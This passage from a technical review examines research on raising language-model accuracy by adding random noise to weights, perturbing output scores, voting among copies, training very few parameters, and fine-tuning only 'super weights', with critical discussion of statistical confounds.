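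The scaling factor at which harm begins depends on the component and the task. Doubling was mildly helpful for the neurons that Wang and colleagues selected, but doubling first-token attention in every head lowered accuracy on MMLU. Scaling GPT-2's arithmetic neurons by 2.5 damaged its poetry, while its sentiment neurons had their full effect only at a factor of about 12. In ZeroTuning, factors close to zero made the model repeat itself, and very large ones made it ignore parts of complex instructions. A safe range for one component therefore gives little guidance for another, and experimenters have to check other tasks as well as the one they want to improve.

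## Random changes to all weights, and training only a few

If enlarging one weight raises a model's score, that weight may have been too small, or many other small changes to the model may also raise the score slightly. To tell which is true, an experimenter needs to know how often a random change does equally well. Gan and Isola (2026) measured this in *Neural Thickets* by adding random noise to every weight at once.

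### Noise in every weight

They make each altered copy of a model by the rule

w′ = w + σε

where σ sets the size of the noise and ε is a random number, drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is an absolute change, unlike scaling. With σ = 0.005, a weight of 0.02 typically changes by about a quarter of its size, but a weight of 2 changes by only about a quarter of a percent. The noise therefore mostly tests the ordinary weights and leaves very large ones almost as they were.

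The solution density is the probability that a randomly changed copy beats the original model's score by at least a margin m. Gan and Isola estimated it for Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes by testing 500 copies of each, made with σ = 0.005, on GSM8K and Countdown. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. For the model with 0.5 billion weights, none of the copies matched or beat the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. For the model with 32 billion weights, the shares were 64% and 60%. The share of copies that gained at least five points also rose with model size.

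The rise from 0% to 64% shows that larger models tolerate this noise much better, but the 64% is weaker evidence that most nearby settings are improvements. If the noise changed some answers at random without affecting the model's ability, the original would be like one more random copy, and its rank among the 500 would be due to chance. At least 64% of the copies would then match or beat it about a third of the time. Testing more copies on the same questions would not help, because they would all be compared with the same original score, which may be high or low by chance.

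Gan and Isola also argue that the copies are specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others. They ranked 500 copies on seven tasks and calculated

D = 1 − the average correlation between the rankings for two tasks

which is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. D increased with model size. However, pure chance would also produce unrelated rankings and a D close to 1. A better test of specialization would rank the copies twice on different questions from the same task and check that the two rankings agree.

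Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They trained it on several kinds of curve, such as straight lines and sine waves, then added random noise to its weights. The noisy versions continued a curve in different ways, and some predicted straight lines better than the original network did. Noise did not help an untrained network or one trained only on straight lines, which already predicted them almost perfectly. This suggests that varied training creates useful variation among networks with nearby weights, though Gan and Isola say they have not established why it appears in large language models.

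### Selection and voting

Their method, RandOpt, uses this variation. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of the model with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, scores each on 200 training questions, and keeps the best 50. All 50 copies then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. The test questions are separate from the training questions, so selecting copies that did well by luck does not inflate the final score.

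The gains were sometimes large. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct rose from 64.8% to 85.0%. On ROCStories, where the model puts five sentences of a story in order, OLMo-3 gained only half a point. Using only the best copy still improved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but by much less than having 50 copies vote.

Part of the gain comes from correcting the format of answers. Gan and Isola broke down the GSM8K results of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where a vote among 50 copies of the model answered 86.7% of the questions correctly. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had found the right number but had not written it in the required format. On 12.3%, the original model was wrong and the vote was right, and on 0.7%, the original model was right and the vote was wrong. Format corrections therefore account for about 60% of the newly credited answers.

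In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and tested whether they require noise in all the weights. Adding noise to all the weights raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to a single component of the first layer, such as one attention or feed-forward matrix, achieved at least 85% of that gain.

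They then left the weights unchanged and altered only the output. They gave each copy its own random list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and added that list to the copy's scores at every step, so a copy might always slightly favour one token and avoid another. Selection and voting stayed the same. They also tried ordinary sampling, in which the unaltered model answers several times with some randomness and the most common answer is chosen, and a model soup, which averages the weights of several models into one.

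| Test (accuracy, %) | Unaltered | Noise in all weights | Random output scores | Ordinary sampling | Model soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| ROCStories | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
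| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 31.9 |

Random output scores matched or beat noise in the weights on five of the seven tests, using 1,000 candidates instead of 5,000. Ordinary sampling, which involves no selection, did nearly as well on most tests. Selection mattered more for weaker models because it removed unreliable copies before the vote.

The ordinary-sampling result conflicts with the original paper. Gan and Isola report 66.8% on Countdown for a vote among samples from the same model, 25 points below the figure in the table. The difference matters because their argument that experts are hidden near the original weights depends partly on noisy copies beating this simpler vote.

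The model soup is the closest of these treatments to a scaling experiment because it produces one altered model that answers alone. It gained 1.8 points on Countdown and lost 1.3 on MATH-500. If small changes in the weights changed the score roughly in proportion, averaging the weights of good copies would keep their average gain. The poor result suggests that most of the benefit comes from combining different answers. But averaging also cancels much of the noise in the weights, so it could remove an improvement that required larger changes.

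Dufour and colleagues show that the large gains do not require useful structure near the trained weights, though they do not rule out such structure. According to their mathematical analysis, which holds for small changes, the two kinds of noise behave alike because noise in the weights affects the answer mainly by shifting the output scores.

Enlarging the super weight in Llama-7B may likewise act partly like a small fixed penalty on stopwords. An experimenter could test this by leaving the weight alone, subtracting a constant from the scores of stopwords, and looking for the same gain on LAMBADA. Finding it would suggest that the gain has more to do with the model's preference for common words than with the size of one weight.

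A model can also become more accurate by favoring certain answers, without improving at the underlying skill. On USPTO, random output scores reached 42.7% accuracy partly because the selected copies chose the most common reaction type more often. When Dufour and colleagues counted every reaction type equally, these copies scored 26.7%, while copies with noise in the weights scored 29.7%.

### Retesting the selected copies

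Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, retested the selected copies individually, so their results are more directly comparable to a scaling experiment, which changes one model, than the results of a vote that combines many. They made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise sizes, scored them on 32 questions, and tested the best 20 on 64 different questions. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least ten percentage points on the new questions. They chose the noise size from other runs to avoid another selection effect.

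On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of 18 models. On average, 20% of the selected copies passed, but the average hides large differences:

| Model | Share of selected copies that passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before chat training | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12% |
| Each of the other ten | 3% or less |

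A gain of ten points on 64 questions means at least seven more correct answers. If noise changed 20% of the answers at random, about 3% of copies that were no better than the original would pass by luck, so the results for the ten models at the bottom are no clear evidence of experts. The 87% figures are far too high to explain this way, although all the copies would pass more easily if the original had, by chance, scored below its true accuracy on the 64 questions.

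The results also do not consistently improve with model size, since a model with three billion weights did much better than one with 27 billion. This need not contradict Gan and Isola, who compared models within one family and also counted much smaller gains. A model that already answers more than 90% of the questions correctly cannot gain ten points.

The search almost always failed on nine other behaviours, including answering in French, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. Gröger and colleagues found experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. Nearby improvements are therefore common for some models and tasks but not for others. Neither study tested Llama-7B on the seven tests that Yu and colleagues used, so it is unknown how often random noise would match the 0.39-point gain from enlarging the model's super weight.

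### Training very few values

Random search changes billions of weights without choosing a direction. Training can choose the direction, and then it may need to adjust remarkably few numbers. Most work of this kind builds on LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds an update

ΔW = BA

where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. Their number is called the rank. Because B and A are thin, they contain far fewer numbers than W, but their product generally changes every entry of it.

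Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, brought a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. As Subramanian and colleagues describe it, the update has the form

ΔW = U(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + ...)Vᵀ

where U and V come from a decomposition of the original matrix and P₁, P₂ and so on are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Each acts like a dial that moves a whole matrix along a fixed direction, so TinyLoRA trains 13 values without restricting the change to 13 weights.

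The 91% is the score after training. The larger model probably had much of the ability already, since the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 79.8% on GSM8K without further training in Gan and Isola's tests. TinyLoRA reached 91% with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

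Wen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Direction or Magnitude?*, separated the direction of an update from its size. They trained a LoRA update of rank one for each of 196 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, kept its direction, and learned its size again as a single number γ:

ΔW = γuvᵀ

where the vectors u and v give the direction. The 196 new numbers gave an average of 88.7% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 88.5% for the original update of 2,523,136 numbers. But those 2.5 million numbers had already supplied the directions. The experiment shows that a good direction needs only one adjustable size per matrix, not that 196 numbers could have learned the tasks unaided.

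Their full method pairs the main directions of each matrix's inputs on examples of the task with random output directions, and learns only how strongly to apply each pair. With 1,024 coefficients per matrix, or about 200,000 in total, it also averaged 88.5%, compared with 88.7% for training every weight of the model.

Gröger and colleagues trained something simpler, one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream at every token of every text. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as LoRA's 74.5%. They conclude that the models already had most of the necessary abilities and needed only a constant shift in their activations to use them. They suggest that the noisy experts are copies in which the noise happened to produce a suitable shift. In support of this, they found experts more often for behaviours that tolerated larger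 errors in the trained vectors.

They also scaled trained vectors for the nine behaviours by different factors. A typical vector kept at least 90% of its benefit between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained size, and at least half between 0.61 and 1.86 times. A trained change can therefore have a fairly narrow range of useful sizes, whereas the super weight of Llama-7B can be doubled without much harm.

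### Training only the largest weights

Training 13 well-placed parameters can adapt a model. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that matter most also works. In OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, they trained between 100 and 8,192 weights that they call super weights and kept the rest fixed, using 2,251 training questions from ARC-Easy.

| What they trained | Number of trained values | OLMo-1B, ARC-Easy (%) | OLMo-7B, ARC-Easy (%) |
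|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65 | 73.3 |
| Super-weight positions | 100 | 25.30 | 26.3 |
| Super-weight positions | 1,000 | about 25 | 26.1 |
| Super-weight positions | 4,096 | 26.30 | 26.1 |
| Super-weight positions | 8,192 | about 25 | about 25 |
| 4,096 positions and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59 | 26.1 |
| Random positions in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18 | – |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.31 million | 68.77 | – |
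| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88 | 77.3 |

Every attempt to train the chosen positions reduced accuracy to chance. Loss on the training questions fell, but perplexity on other text rose enormously. OLMo-1B's accuracy on WinoGrande also fell close to chance.

OLMo-1B scored 64.18% after training 4,096 random weights, about 38 points more than after training the same number of super-weight positions. This is the best evidence that the choice of weights matters, but it comes from one random seed, in one model, with one number of weights. The gap is so large that another seed would probably not reverse it. The gain of 3.5 points over the model's score before this training is less certain, because results for the same method can differ by more than that between experiments. LoRA on the attention matrices scored 66.88% in one experiment but averaged 62.90% over ten seeds in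 another.

The name "super weight" is also misleading here, because Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the 100 trained weights are not on their list. Subramanian and colleagues give two inconsistent accounts of how they chose the 100 weights. In their methods section, they say they ranked the weights of all attention and feed-forward matrices by size, but in their discussion of limitations, they say they used the positions that Yu and colleagues found from activation spikes. If they ranked by size, 48 of the top 100 weights were outside the down projections, while all the random weights were inside them, so the control differed in the location of the weights as well as their size.

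### Why moderate enlargement and training differ

The trained weights in OLMo-1B changed by 8.19% on average and by 30.89% at most. These changes are small compared with those tested in Llama-7B, where increasing the super weight by half or more did no harm. The two results are compatible, but nobody has established which of several differences explains the contrast.

The sweep changed one weight at a time, while training changed at least 100 together. By the second-order formula, changing 100 weights together can raise the loss by up to 100 times the sum of the increases from changing each weight alone.

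The zeroing replication in OLMo-7B suggests that the known super weights don't fully explain the collapse in accuracy. Zeroing two of them left ARC-Easy accuracy at 60.5%, but training 100 positions lowered it to 26.3%. Unless training changed those two weights more harmfully than zeroing does, the other weights must have contributed.

Step size is another plausible cause. AdamW, the optimizer they used, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of its gradient's size. With batches of 16 questions and three passes through the data, training took about 420 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight could move by about 0.04, or 20% of the average size of the chosen weights (0.206). The output changes by this movement multiplied by the activation that the weight receives, so if the activation is 50 times the usual size, the output changes 50 times as much. A learning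 rate that works for random weights could therefore be much too high for the chosen ones.

Subramanian and colleagues propose a related explanation, in which large activations produce large gradients and each update makes the next one more harmful. They did not test this feedback directly, but they measured activations and sensitivity in another model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In a few layers, some inputs were about 50 times the average. But the curvature of the loss at the candidate weights had a median of 0.86 times that at random weights, and a tiny change to a candidate affected the loss a median of 1.09 times as much as the same change to a random weight. The typical candidate was therefore no more sensitive than a random weight, although they emphasize the highest ratios, which exceed 70. The measurements also do not establish that this model has any super weights.

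The experiments tested three other explanations. Training the neighbouring weights as well did not prevent the collapse, so a lack of adjustable neighbours is probably not the cause. The model still worked after training at random positions, which suggests that training only a few weights is not enough to cause the collapse. LoRA on the down projections suggests that those matrices can be trained safely, though each of these controls used one seed. The paper mainly concludes that successful training needs coordinated changes across a whole layer. The random-position result counts against a strict version of this claim, because those changes had no such coordination.

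Differences between models are also untested. Yu and colleagues published sweep scores for Llama and Mistral but not OLMo, and no one has trained only the super weight of Llama-7B. The direction of the changes could also matter, since Llama-7B tolerates a larger super weight better than a smaller one. Subramanian and colleagues report only how far the weights moved, not in which direction.

A few experiments on OLMo-1B that need little compute would narrow down the possible explanations. After the collapse, an experimenter could restore only the two listed super weights to their original values and see whether accuracy recovers. Multiplying all the trained changes by factors between 0 and 1 would show how large the joint change must be before the model fails. Repeating the training with a learning rate 50 times lower would test the step-size explanation. Training one super weight alone would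 be the closest comparison with the sweep.
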